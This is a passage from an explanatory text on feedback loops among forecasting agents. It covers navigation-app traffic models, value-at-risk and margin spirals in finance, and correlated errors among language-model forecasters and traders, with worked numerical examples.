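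For the apps, the stable profile and the Nash equilibrium coincide, because every forecast at the stable profile is exactly right and no app can improve on that. They differ if the agents trade. Suppose a share offers a profit of 10 cents per unit, and each unit that anyone buys lowers the profit on every unit by 0.1 cents. An agent that buys x units earns x times the profit per unit, less a holding cost of x²/2 cents. If it treats the latest profit per unit as given, it does best to buy one unit for each cent of that profit. This gives the same loop as before, and five agents each settle at 6.67 units and earn 22.2 cents. At the Nash equilibrium, each agent accounts for how its own buying lowers the profit per unit, so it buys 6.25 units and earns 23.4 cents.

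Narang and colleagues compared the Nash equilibrium with the stable profile in a simulation of Uber and Lyft, built on real ride data from eleven places in Boston. Each platform set prices, and its demand depended on its own prices and its rival's. The platforms together achieved about 90% of the best possible combined result at the Nash equilibrium, compared with 83% at the stable profile. The simulation used a rule of thumb that a 50% price rise cuts demand by 75%, so the gap might be different with a measured response to prices.

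### Navigation apps

Drivers choose their routes at different times, and apps update travel times throughout the day. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, modeled this with a steady stream of drivers who choose between two identical roads. Most drivers take the road that an app reports as faster. Travel time on each road increases exponentially with the number of cars on it.

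When reports are up to date, traffic settles whenever the roads can carry it, but when reports are old, drivers keep joining a road after it has become the slower one and then avoid it long after it has cleared. In one set of runs, traffic was about 85% of what the two roads could carry, and the roads started slightly out of balance. The imbalance died away when the reports had a short delay, but a long delay made it grow until both roads jammed, though an even split would have kept both moving. According to the model's equations, the imbalance grows at this level of traffic if the delay is more than about 5.5 times as long as it takes to drive the empty road, or 11 minutes for a two-minute stretch.

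Krall and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated individual cars on a five-by-five grid of streets, with random arrivals and destinations. They also varied the share of drivers who had the app, which changed the combined influence of the reports. When reports were old, the grid could carry more traffic if some drivers ignored them and chose at random. With the longest delay in that test, 15 times the empty-street travel time, giving the reports to nobody could work better than giving them to everybody. When reports were nearly current, jams became more likely as more drivers went without the app.

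Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, found oscillations without any delay in the reports. In their model, drivers shift gradually towards the faster road, and many are still arriving when it stops being faster. On two congested parallel highways, traffic swings back and forth forever, with swings that neither grow nor fade. Bianchin and Pasqualetti compared the model with sensor readings from two freeways in Southern California, SR60 and I10, for Friday 6 March 2020, and judged the two consistent. This is weak evidence that apps caused the real swings, because the readings cover one day on one pair of roads and the sensors counted cars without recording who was using an app.

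Other models are stable. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) proves that traffic on two routes always converges to a single equilibrium if app users respond immediately to current travel times. The model includes limits on how many cars each road can take. It differs from the unstable models in having no lag between a change on the road and the drivers' full response to it.

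Traffic can settle into a stable pattern and still flow badly. Toso and colleagues show that when many drivers use apps and follow them closely, average travel times can rise and some cars may queue at the entrance, even when the two routes together have room for everyone. Another simulation, in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017), reached a Nash equilibrium once about 17% of drivers used an app. Travel times on the available routes became equal, partly because the apps had moved traffic from highways onto smaller roads.

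The content of traffic reports matters as well as their age. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of reports that guarantees a single stable equilibrium on parallel routes and keeps traffic flowing freely on every route.

### Linear responses and simultaneous updates

The app example and the chaos theorem both assume that the outcome responds linearly to the forecasts. This assumption matters less for stability than it may seem, because the loop gain only has to describe small movements around the equilibrium. The convergence theorem of Narang and colleagues requires only that the response have limited sensitivity, not that it be linear.

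The linear assumption matters more for what happens after stability is lost. In the app example, the swings in delay grow without limit, which cannot happen on a real road. In Krall and colleagues' model, the swings end in a jam, and in Piliouras and Yu's, the limits on the weights make them chaotic. Piliouras and Yu leave open whether their threshold exists for other learning rules and other kinds of response. Their chaos proof is narrower than their convergence proof because it covers only agents that start out identical, which could describe copies of a single AI model but not a market of competing firms.

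Assuming that all agents update at once is a more serious weakness, at least for negative feedback. Suppose the twelve apps retrain one at a time, in rotation, and the road responds before the next app takes its turn. Starting from forecasts of zero, the delay falls from 10 minutes to 2.8 over the first rotation and is 4.56 after the second, close to the stable value of 4.55. Rotation would make any number of such apps settle, because each one retrains on the delay that the previous one left and corrects for it. Rotation doesn't help with positive feedback. Twelve agents push the outcome past 31 in the first rotation, and it keeps growing.

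Real agents rarely update at exactly the same moment, but delayed information can have the same effect as if they did. In Krall and colleagues' simulation, drivers set off one after another but still overreacted together because they all read the same outdated reports. The danger of negative feedback among AI agents therefore depends more on how soon each agent can see what the others have done than on whether they act at the same time.

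Farina and Perdomo give a stability guarantee that holds however the data respond, whether or not the response is linear. They study no-regret learning, in which a learner's average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If every learner uses this approach, a random mixture of the models they have used over time becomes stable. But the latest models, which are the ones in use, can keep changing because the guarantee applies only to the mixture.

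Experiments with AI agents as travelers have only just begun. *AgenticMobility* (2026) presents an open-source platform for simulating such agents. In its demonstration, the agents changed their departure times but mostly kept to their routes. Experiments have not yet established how these choices affect traffic as a whole.

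## Value-at-risk spirals and how they compare with unstable retraining

Funds that sell after a price fall push the price down further, unlike drivers, who ease congestion when they avoid a crowded road. Danielsson and Shin argue that endogenous risk of this kind does more damage in financial markets than exogenous risk, which comes from outside shocks. In *Financial Risk Forecasting*, Danielsson (2025) compares endogenous risk to poker, where a player's bets change how the others play, and exogenous risk to roulette, where bets have no effect on the ball.

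Prices can set off this feedback because, as Danielsson and colleagues point out, they both carry information about what an asset is worth and force some of its owners to act. If a share falls from $10 to $9, an investor with no debts can treat the fall as information and ignore it or buy more. A fund with a loss limit may have to sell, even if its managers think the share is cheap.

### Perceived and actual risk

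Perceived risk is the risk that a model calculates, usually from recent price changes. Actual risk also includes what would happen if many owners had to sell at once, which can't be seen in a record of stable prices. In a boom, perceived risk can fall while actual risk rises. Stable prices lower perceived risk, so firms with risk limits may borrow and buy more, which increases the positions they would have to sell in a crisis.

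Almost every risk model in use assumes that a firm's own trades do not affect prices. Danielsson and colleagues think this is fairly harmless on perhaps 99.9% of trading days. On the remaining days, many firms hit their risk limits together and all sell the same assets. Modelers have little data on such days. Danielsson and colleagues count fewer than a dozen episodes of extreme international turmoil in about fifty years, each with a different cause. They conclude that risk models understate risk in calm periods and overstate it in crises.

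### A spiral in numbers

Many trading firms limit their value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio is estimated not to exceed over a set period with a set probability. Suppose a fund's one-day VaR at 99% may not exceed $5 million. If daily returns follow a bell curve, the loss exceeds 2.33 times the volatility, which is the standard deviation of returns, on one day in a hundred. At a volatility of 1%, that threshold is 2.33% of the holding, so the fund can hold about $215 million. If estimated volatility rises to 1.25%, the fund can hold only $172 million and must sell $43 million. It must sell even if the price has swung for a few days and returned to where it started, leaving the fund with no loss.

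The sale itself then enters the data. Suppose the fund updates its estimate every day with an exponentially weighted average, a popular method:

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest return)²

The variance is the square of the volatility. Suppose also that selling $100 million of the asset lowers its price by 1%. If only one fund follows this rule, its sale lowers the price by 0.43%. That is small compared with the estimated volatility of 1.25%, so the estimate drops to 1.22% and the selling stops. The table shows what happens if ten identical funds follow the rule.

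| Round | Estimated volatility | Holding allowed per fund | Sale per fund | Price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | $172 million | $43 million | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.61% | $134 million | $31 million | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.73% | $124 million | $5 million | 0.5% |

After the third round, the estimate falls to 1.68% and the funds may buy a little again. By then, the price has fallen by 7.7% without any bad news. In the first round alone, each fund lost more than $7 million on the holdings it kept, although the rule was supposed to make daily losses above $5 million rare. With twenty funds, the price would fall by about 25%.

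This example shows both errors that Danielsson and colleagues describe. The original estimate of 1% was too low because no fund's model included the other funds' forced sales, and the final estimate of 1.68% may be too high because the selling has stopped. Even if the price then stayed constant, the estimate would take 17 trading days to return to 1%.

### How volatility rises as capital falls

The funds in the example did not anticipate the feedback. In the model from *Balance sheet capacity and endogenous risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2011), the feedback amplifies shocks even though institutions understand it perfectly.

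The model has two groups of traders. Financial institutions maximize expected profit without regard to risk, except that their VaR may not exceed their capital. Value investors buy more of the asset when it is cheap, and random shifts in their demand are the only outside shocks. The interest rate is fixed, so any amplification must come from the VaR limit.

An institution at its VaR limit has a ratio of assets to capital equal to 1/VaR, where VaR is measured per dollar of assets. If volatility doubles, this ratio halves. The institution's attitude to risk has not changed, though an outside observer might think it had become more risk-averse.

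Volatility depends on how much the institutions trade, and their trading depends on how volatile they believe the market to be. In equilibrium the belief is correct. If V is the institutions' total capital, the volatility σ satisfies

σ = σ₀ + (V/k)·(σ + V·dσ/dV)

Here σ₀ is the volatility that the outside shocks would cause alone. The constant k is larger when there are more value investors or the VaR limit is stricter. The σ inside the brackets represents the trading caused by gains and losses of capital, and V·dσ/dV represents the effect of revising beliefs about volatility as capital changes. If beliefs stayed fixed, the second term would vanish and σ would be σ₀/(1 − V/k), which is the formula for a lasting push with a loop gain of V/k.

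With the parameters Danielsson and colleagues use for their graphs, σ₀ is 40% a year and k comes to 12.5. The solution then gives the following volatilities, with capital in the model's own units.

| Capital V | Annual volatility |
|---|---|
| 19 | 13% |
| 12 | 30% |
| 9.3 | 40% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 0 | 40% |

Well-capitalized institutions buy when the price falls, which absorbs shocks and keeps volatility below 40%. When capital is short, a price fall reduces it further and tightens the value-at-risk limit, so the institutions sell. Volatility therefore rises steeply but continuously, more than quadrupling as capital falls from 19 to 4. With no capital, volatility returns to 40%, because no institutions are left to sell.

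In a simulated price path, the same shocks caused a larger boom and then a larger crash with the institutions than without them. In a version with two assets, the prices started to move together even though nothing outside the market linked them. Institutions that hit their limit sell whatever they own, so holding several assets protects them least when they are forced to sell.

Danielsson and colleagues chose these parameters to resemble high-risk stocks rather than estimating them from data. They say that almost any other values would give curves of the same shape. The model is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

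### Margin and liquidity spirals

A fund can relax its own VaR limit, but not a limit set by its lenders. A trader who buys assets with borrowed money must put up part of the price, called the margin or haircut. With $10 million of capital and a 10% margin, the trader can hold $100 million of assets. If the price falls by 2%, the assets are worth $98 million and the capital is $8 million, which supports only $80 million of assets, so the trader must sell $18 million.

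If the fall also makes the lender raise the margin to 12.5%, the $8 million supports only $64 million, and the forced sale grows to $34 million. The loss of capital and the higher margin both cause selling, which can cause further losses and margin increases.

Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen modeled this problem in 2009 as an interaction between two kinds of liquidity. Funding liquidity is how easily traders can borrow, and market liquidity is how easily they can trade without moving the price. Traders who normally buy from forced sellers often use borrowed money. When lenders raise margins, these buyers withdraw, so each forced sale moves the price further. Lenders see a more volatile market and raise margins again.

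Danielsson and colleagues worry that central clearing could strengthen this spiral. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a derivatives contract so that one firm's default doesn't bring down the other. To protect itself, it collects margin from both sides as prices move. Each contract becomes safer, but more firms may need cash on the same bad day. Part of this feedback existed before clearing, because 70% of privately traded derivatives already had collateral behind them, according to an industry association.

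### The loop gain of forced selling

The loop gain κ of a forced-selling spiral depends on three quantities: s, the share of the market held by funds that follow a selling rule; b, the percentage of its holding that each fund sells for every 1% fall in price; and I, the percentage by which the price falls when funds sell 1% of the market.

1. The price falls by x%.
2. Each fund under the rule sells bx% of its holding, which together makes sbx% of the market.
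3. These sales lower the price by a further I·sbx%.

Each trip around the loop therefore adds a further fall κ = s·b·I times the size of the previous one. If κ is below 1, an initial fall of x₀ from outside the loop leads to a total fall of x₀/(1 − κ).

For a fund that holds m times its own capital, b is m − 1. Danielsson's bank from the first section held assets worth five times its equity. When the price fell by 10%, the bank had to sell $400 of assets out of an original $1,000, or 4% for every 1% fall. The multiple is 4 rather than 5 because the price fall had already reduced the value of the holding. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives the same loop gain for AI wealth advisers and warns that leaving out this correction overstates the gain.

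Suppose b is 4, as for the bank, and selling 1% of the market lowers the price by 2%, so I is 2. If a share s of the market is under the rule, the gain is 8s, which reaches 1 when s is 12.5%. In general, this critical share is 1/(bI).

| Share of market under the rule | κ | Multiplier 1/(1 − κ) | Final fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.5 | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 5 | 5% |
| 11.9% | 0.95 | 20 | 20% |
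| 12.5% | 1 | None | Keeps growing |

The share under the rule almost doubles between the first row and the third, while the final fall grows tenfold. A regulator who saw a 1% shock become a 2% fall could easily conclude that the market had room for many more such funds. Kohli iterated the rule on a computer and got multipliers of 2.00, 5.00 and 19.89 for these three gains. This confirms the algebra but is not evidence of how large κ is in any real market.

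A limit that has no effect in calm markets can have a high gain in a crisis, because b and I change with conditions. In the example with ten VaR funds, the second-round fall was 0.71 times the first, and the third was 0.18 times the second. With twenty funds, the ratios were 1.6 and 0.35. That spiral grew at first and then died out, so no single value of κ describes all of it.

### Price impact that flattens

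The linear formula assumes that selling twice as much lowers the price twice as far, but studies of large orders support a square-root law, under which selling four times as much lowers the price only twice as far. Each extra sale then lowers the price less than the one before, so the gain falls as the cascade grows.

In the table's critical case, an initial 1% fall leads funds to sell 0.5% of the market, which lowers the price by another 1%. With linear impact, the total fall grows from 1% to 2%, 3%, 4% and so on. Under a square-root law with the same first step, a total fall of x% becomes (1 + √x)% in the next round. The total then grows from 1% to 2%, 2.41%, 2.55% and 2.60%, and settles at 2.62%.

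Small shocks can still do harm. The square root is steepest near zero, so in this formula a shock of 0.01% would grow into a fall of about 1%. Actual rules often avoid this by ignoring small moves. The agents in Kohli's simulation, for instance, trade an asset only when their holding is more than half a percentage point off target.

The flattening of price impact also fails to help if buyers withdraw as volatility rises. If quadrupling sales doubles their impact, and the turmoil doubles it again, impact is again proportional to sales. Kohli found no critical share within the simulation's calibrated range. But when market stress could triple the price impact of each day's trades, one of three simulated economies collapsed.

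### Risk estimates as retrained models

Both theories are built around a fixed point. *Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2009) defines equilibrium risk as a fixed point of the map from perceived to actual risk, meaning that if everyone acts on the estimate, the market is exactly as risky as estimated. Performative stability is the same condition with a model in place of the risk estimate.

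A fund that updates its volatility estimate every evening is retraining a model with one parameter. Suppose the actual daily volatility is 0.5% plus half of the funds' estimate, because a higher estimate causes more forced trading. If every fund estimates 2%, the actual volatility is 1.5%. If they then adopt 1.5% as their estimate, the actual volatility falls to 1.25%, and with further updates the estimates approach 1%. If more funds adopt the rule and the sensitivity of actual volatility to the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the stable estimate rises to 2.5%, even though the outside shocks are the same.

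| Forced selling | Performative prediction |
|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Model parameters θ |
| Selling rules together with price impact | Distribution map D |
| Updating the estimate from new prices | Retraining |
| Loop gain κ | Ratio εβ/γ |
| Equilibrium risk | Performatively stable model |
| Share of the market under the rule | Collective influence |

The distribution map has to include the funds' selling rules as well as price impact, because a risk estimate changes the price data only if some fund trades on it. The same estimate can therefore be safe in one market and dangerous in another, even if the same sale would move prices equally in both.

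The gain κ describes one loop, while the ratio εβ/γ is only an upper limit on how strongly any disturbance can grow. In the linear model, the price diverges when κ exceeds 1, but retraining may still settle when the ratio exceeds 1. β and γ describe how the best-fitting model responds to new data, so they don't apply to a fund that sells because of a fixed limit, which isn't looking for a best fit.

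*Performative Market Making* (2025) applies the theory to dealers who continuously offer to buy and sell an asset. It proves that a performatively stable trading strategy exists, meaning a strategy the dealer would choose again after seeing the market that results from using it.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, combine AI trading and retraining in one model. Their loop gain, r, is φρβ/λ′, where φ is the share of institutions using AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is the strength of the feedback from prices to the values being forecast, and λ′ is price impact. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. They note that any model of amplifying feedback produces the multiplier 1/(1 − r), so finding it in data would not be enough to identify the mechanism. In their model, AI systems retrain on prices their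 own forecasts have moved, whereas a forced-selling spiral works through balance sheets.

Meng and Chen's formula divides by price impact, which is the opposite of how κ treats it. In a forced-selling spiral, a higher impact raises the gain because each sale moves the price further. Meng and Chen probably divide by it because their model builds on one in which informed traders choose how much to trade, and trade less when their orders move the price more, whereas a fund at its VaR limit can't choose how much to sell. They also say that AI adoption erodes market depth, the market's ability to absorb trades, but in their equation price impact falls as adoption rises, which would mean a deeper market. Their estimate of β is also uncertain because it comes from how long gaps between prices and underlying values persist, and feedback from AI forecasts is only one possible cause of that.

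### Limits that bind and funds that fail

A VaR limit has no effect until a fund reaches it. A fund that is allowed $215 million but holds $150 million adds nothing to the loop gain until its volatility estimate passes 1.43%, after which every further increase in the estimate forces it to sell. In his slides, Danielsson calls the threshold at which such trading rules destabilize a market "critical but unknown".

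This makes the gain hard to measure. A developer can deploy two slightly different models and compare the data they produce, but if both leave the funds below their limits, the measured sensitivity is zero. The convergence theorem is still valid, but its sensitivity has to cover every pair of models, including those that push the funds past their limits, so the estimate from calm data is wrong.

Some rules also trigger large sales all at once. In Kohli's simulation, some agents halve their exposure when their losses exceed 15%. If many agents reach that threshold together, a tiny price change can cause a large sale. A finite sensitivity can't describe this jump, as with the road that jams when the forecast is at or below one half.

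Bankruptcy is another difference. A developer whose retraining diverges can load an earlier version of the model and start again, but a fund that has lost its capital can't return to its earlier position. Danielsson's bank owed $800 on assets worth $1,000, so a 20% fall would wipe out its equity before it sold anything. The effect on prices would then depend on whether its creditors sold the assets in a hurry or another bank took them over and held them.

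Failure also ends spirals that would continue forever in the linear model. In the critical case above, funds under the rule hold 12.5% of the market, and selling 1% of the market lowers the price by 2%. Once the funds have sold everything, their sales have lowered the price by about 25%, and the rule can force no more sales. A gain above 1 therefore means that the spiral will grow, but how far it grows depends on how much the funds have left to sell and who is willing to buy it.

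### When the data depend on history

The basic theory of performative prediction leaves out history, but a fund that has just lost half its capital reacts differently to the same risk estimate than it did before. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data:

new data = Tr(previous data; current model)

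Tr is called the transition map, and the previous data are the state. A stable point pairs a model with data such that the model is the best fit to the data and deploying it again leaves the data unchanged.

Memory can make retraining unstable. In one of their examples, the next outcome is 1 plus ε times the current forecast plus ε times the previous outcome. With squared error, retraining sets the forecast equal to the previous outcome, so the next outcome is 1 + 2ε times the forecast. The loop gain is 2ε, compared with ε if the past had no direct effect. With ε = 0.6 and a first forecast of 1, the forecasts run as follows:

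| Version | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 7.44 |
| Later | Settles at 2.5 | Grows without limit |

Brown and colleagues prove that retraining settles if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. For squared error, this condition requires ε to be below one half, while the theory without memory only requires it to be below 1.

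A developer could easily miss this instability because changing the forecast by 1 changes the next outcome by only 0.6. But if the new forecast stays in place, the change carries over from round to round and eventually adds up to 0.6/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5. Waiting for the data to settle before each retraining would not help, because the gain per retraining would then be 1.5.

Other kinds of memory only slow the response down. Suppose a fraction δ of the population reacts to the new model in each round, while the rest of the data stay the same. The loop gain becomes 1 − δ + δε, which is below 1 whenever ε is. If ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the gain is 0.95, so retraining still settles but takes many more rounds. This kind of delay can help when feedback is negative. An ε of −1.2 would cause growing swings without memory, but with δ = 0.5 the gain is only −0.1. This delay differs from that of the drivers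 who all acted on old traffic reports, because only some people change their behavior in each round.

Brown and colleagues tested slow responses by extending the earlier simulation of bank loan applicants. They divided the applicants into three groups, which reacted to the current model, the previous one and the one before that. Waiting for all three groups to catch up before retraining often reduced the number of retrainings but always took more time overall. Waiting made little difference to fairness. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received about 2% more favorable predictions than the slowest, with or without the wait.

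*Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that this setting resembles reinforcement learning, where each action also changes the situation for the next one. For a VaR fund, the state would include its capital, its holdings and its current volatility estimate. Brown and colleagues admit that an institution has no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. Their theorem is therefore conditional, and useful mainly for showing which kinds of memory are dangerous.

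Farina and Perdomo extend their no-regret guarantee to any dependence on history, but this does not establish whether prices settle. A learner could satisfy the guarantee throughout a crash, because the guarantee compares models only on data from the crash and does not account for what would have happened under other models.

A market's history can also keep it from recovering after the original cause is gone. Meng and Chen model human analysts who lose their skills as they rely on AI. If the pressure to use AI later falls back to the level at which firms abandoned human judgment, they do not return to it, because that judgment has become worse. They prove that this cannot happen in a class of models where analysts' precision stays fixed, but accept that slow changes in capital or borrowing limits could prevent recovery in the same way.

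### A crash can be performatively stable

A performatively stable model only has to fit the data it produces, and that data can come from a crash. Suppose funds stay below their VaR limits as long as they estimate daily volatility at 2% or less, and actual volatility is then 1%. If they estimate more than 2%, they hit their limits, and they sell after prices fall and buy back after prices rise, which pushes actual volatility up to 3%. Estimates of 1% and 3% are then both performatively stable, because each matches the volatility in the next batch of data.

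Suppose volatility starts at 1% and an outside crisis raises it to 3%. With the weights from the earlier example, the estimate passes 2% after eight days. If the crisis ended on the ninth day, volatility would stay at 3% because the funds' own trading would sustain it. If the crisis ended after seven days instead, the estimate would drift back to 1%.

*Self-Fulfilling Risk Panics* (Bacchetta, Tille and van Wincoop, 2010) uses a similar idea to explain panics in which risk jumps without any large change in the economy. In that model, uncertainty about tomorrow's price depends on how uncertain people expect to be tomorrow. This can produce several equilibria, and a change in expectations can move the market from a calm equilibrium to a risky one. The panic does more damage when the economy is already weak.

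The model of Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand instead attributes high volatility to institutions' losses. It has only one solution for each level of capital, so a change of mood alone can't cause a panic. In their *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, banks that expect trouble do bring about turmoil, even when outside risks are constant, but the expectation is correct because the banks are short of capital. This distinction affects what a central bank should do. If beliefs alone keep the market in a crash, a credible promise to buy might be enough to end it, but if institutions are short of capital, somebody has to replace the money they lost.

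In either case, retraining on recent data will not move the market out of the high-volatility state. In the two-state example, every new volatility estimate is 3%, and each fund that trades on it helps keep it accurate. Volatility falls only if enough funds trade as though it were already lower, which means exceeding the risk limits implied by their own estimates.

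## Similar forecasts and simultaneous selling

Funds that reach their value-at-risk limits sell together because their rules require it. Agents can also sell together because they make similar forecasts, for example when a hundred of them run on the same AI model and misread the same company report. People often call both herding, but they affect different terms in the recursion x(t+1) = a + g·x(t). A shared mistake adds to the push a, while a rule to sell after prices fall adds to the loop gain g.

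If a hundred agents share a mistake but ignore price changes, they sell once and stop. But if they all sell after a 2% fall in the market, any shock large enough to trigger that rule can start a cascade, even if they disagree about every company. Similar forecasts and price-triggered selling can also overlap. An agent that extrapolates recent price changes sells because of its forecast, but that forecast depends on the price, so the agent also raises g. Kohli cites a study in which language models extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasters did.

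### The variance floor

Suppose N agents forecast the same price, and each forecast has an error with mean zero and variance σ². If the errors are independent, they tend to cancel, and the variance of their average is σ²/N. If they have an average correlation of ρ, each pair has an average covariance of ρσ². The variance of the sum contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

Var(sum of errors) = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

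Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average error) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the term (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but leaves ρσ², the variance floor, unchanged. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally reliable. It equals N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as N grows but never exceeds it.

| Average correlation ρ | Effective number, 10 agents | Effective number, 1,000 agents | Limit as N grows |
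|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The floor matters more in a market than in an opinion poll because agents trade on their errors. If 1,000 agents each place an order whose error has a standard deviation of one share, the error in their combined order has a standard deviation of about 32 shares if the errors are independent and about 707 if ρ is 0.5. The formula leaves out any constant bias. If every agent always overestimates by 5%, the average does too, whatever ρ is.

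When forecasts differ, their average has a lower squared error than the individual forecasts have on average. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity that the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance around the average. If two agents give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 and it happens, their squared errors average 0.10, their variance is 0.01, and the average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. If both agents had said 0.7, averaging would not have reduced the error.

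### Algorithmic monoculture and how to measure it

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formally analyzed the problem of shared models in 2021, under the name algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organization and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Two employers might each screen applicants more accurately with the same program than with their own staff, but both would overlook the same good applicants.

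Using models from different companies offers limited protection because they often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models shared errors more often, even across companies. In a study of forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions. At that correlation, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 among 15 small models estimating unfamiliar quantities, or about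 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values.

Copies of a single model usually make even more similar forecasts. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B bet against one another on which of two answers was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 did not make the market more accurate. Mixing in a second model raised the equivalent number of independent forecasters to about 2.3. Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people like. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. However, their questions test common misconceptions,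 which models may share for other reasons.

Error correlations can also overstate how similarly the models reason. On a yes-or-no question, the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two forecasters answer 50% to every question without any reasoning, their errors still have a correlation of 1. Some of Spiro's 0.77 must therefore come from outcomes that no one could have foreseen. The same effect may explain why, in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), the correlation of squared errors among six models was 0.42 for events before a cutoff date and 0.62 for later ones. Most of the models could have learned some of the earlier outcomes in training, whereas the leading models tended to give the same cautious probabilities for later events.

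Question difficulty causes a similar problem. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the correlation disappeared and some turned slightly negative. They also found that this correction can go too far, because if all the models in a sample make the same mistakes, the method treats those questions as hard and detects no monoculture. The variance floor is the same in either case, since the average forecast is wrong whether the models share a flaw or the question is too hard for all of them. The remedy depends on the cause, though, because mixing models doesn't help with a question that they all get wrong in the same way.

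*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found large differences between models' forecasts of events even when the models received the same market data and news. On the 113 questions that Aitchison and colleagues studied, most leading models gave similar probabilities, but Grok 4's differed more. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of five models, yet removing it from the best combination reduced accuracy more than removing any other model. Correlated errors also occur in forecasts that don't come from language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combining COVID-19 forecasts reduced the error by 34%, whereas combining independent, unbiased forecasts would have reduced it by 97%.

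The similarity of agents' trades is what moves a price, and only a few studies measure it directly. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 AI agents $100,000 each in pretend money and let them trade at live American market prices for seven days in October 2026. All 50 agents that ran on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSM, including the ten that could not communicate. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. With DeepSeek's model, isolated agents had 14% of their money in the same stocks on average, compared with 30 to 40% in groups that shared posts or notes. Each combination of model and communication method had only one group, so chance may explain some of these differences. But the isolated agents' purchases show that AI traders can make similar trades without copying one another.

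### When AI traders improve prices and when they distort them

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for a variance floor in trading decisions. They divided each agent's order into a corrective part, which is proportional to the gap between a share's fair value and its price, and a remainder r:

order = λ·(fair value − price) + r

Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100, and an agent that buys λ = 1.5 shares per dollar of underpricing places an order for 34 shares. The $20 gap explains 30 of them, and the other four may reflect a recent price trend, a news story or the model's biases. The 30 shares push the price towards fair value. Across many agents, the unexplained parts of the orders average out if they are independent. If they are positively correlated, the variance of their average never falls below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation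 between any two agents' unexplained parts and σ² is the variance of each.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 scenarios, which varied the price gap, recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario, estimated λ for each model, and calculated the correlation between the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general capability tests had more strongly correlated remainders. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging across a large population would reduce the variance about as much as averaging across two independent traders.

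The statistics overstate how certain the link with capability is. The 21 pairs come from seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so they are not 21 independent observations. Most of the models were also small, cheap versions. The calculation removes only the response to the price gap, so the remainder includes sensible reactions to an analyst's opinion. More capable models may agree more because they use the same information better, rather than because they share more mistakes.

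Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for a single share over 100 rounds. Its fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each simulation, copies of one language model traded alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to fair value as AI agents replaced noise traders.

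| Model | Correction strength λ | Average gap between price and fair value, AI traders only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet, the most capable of the three, left the largest gap, probably because it traded cautiously. It bought or sold less for each dollar of mispricing, so the price took longer to catch up after each jump.

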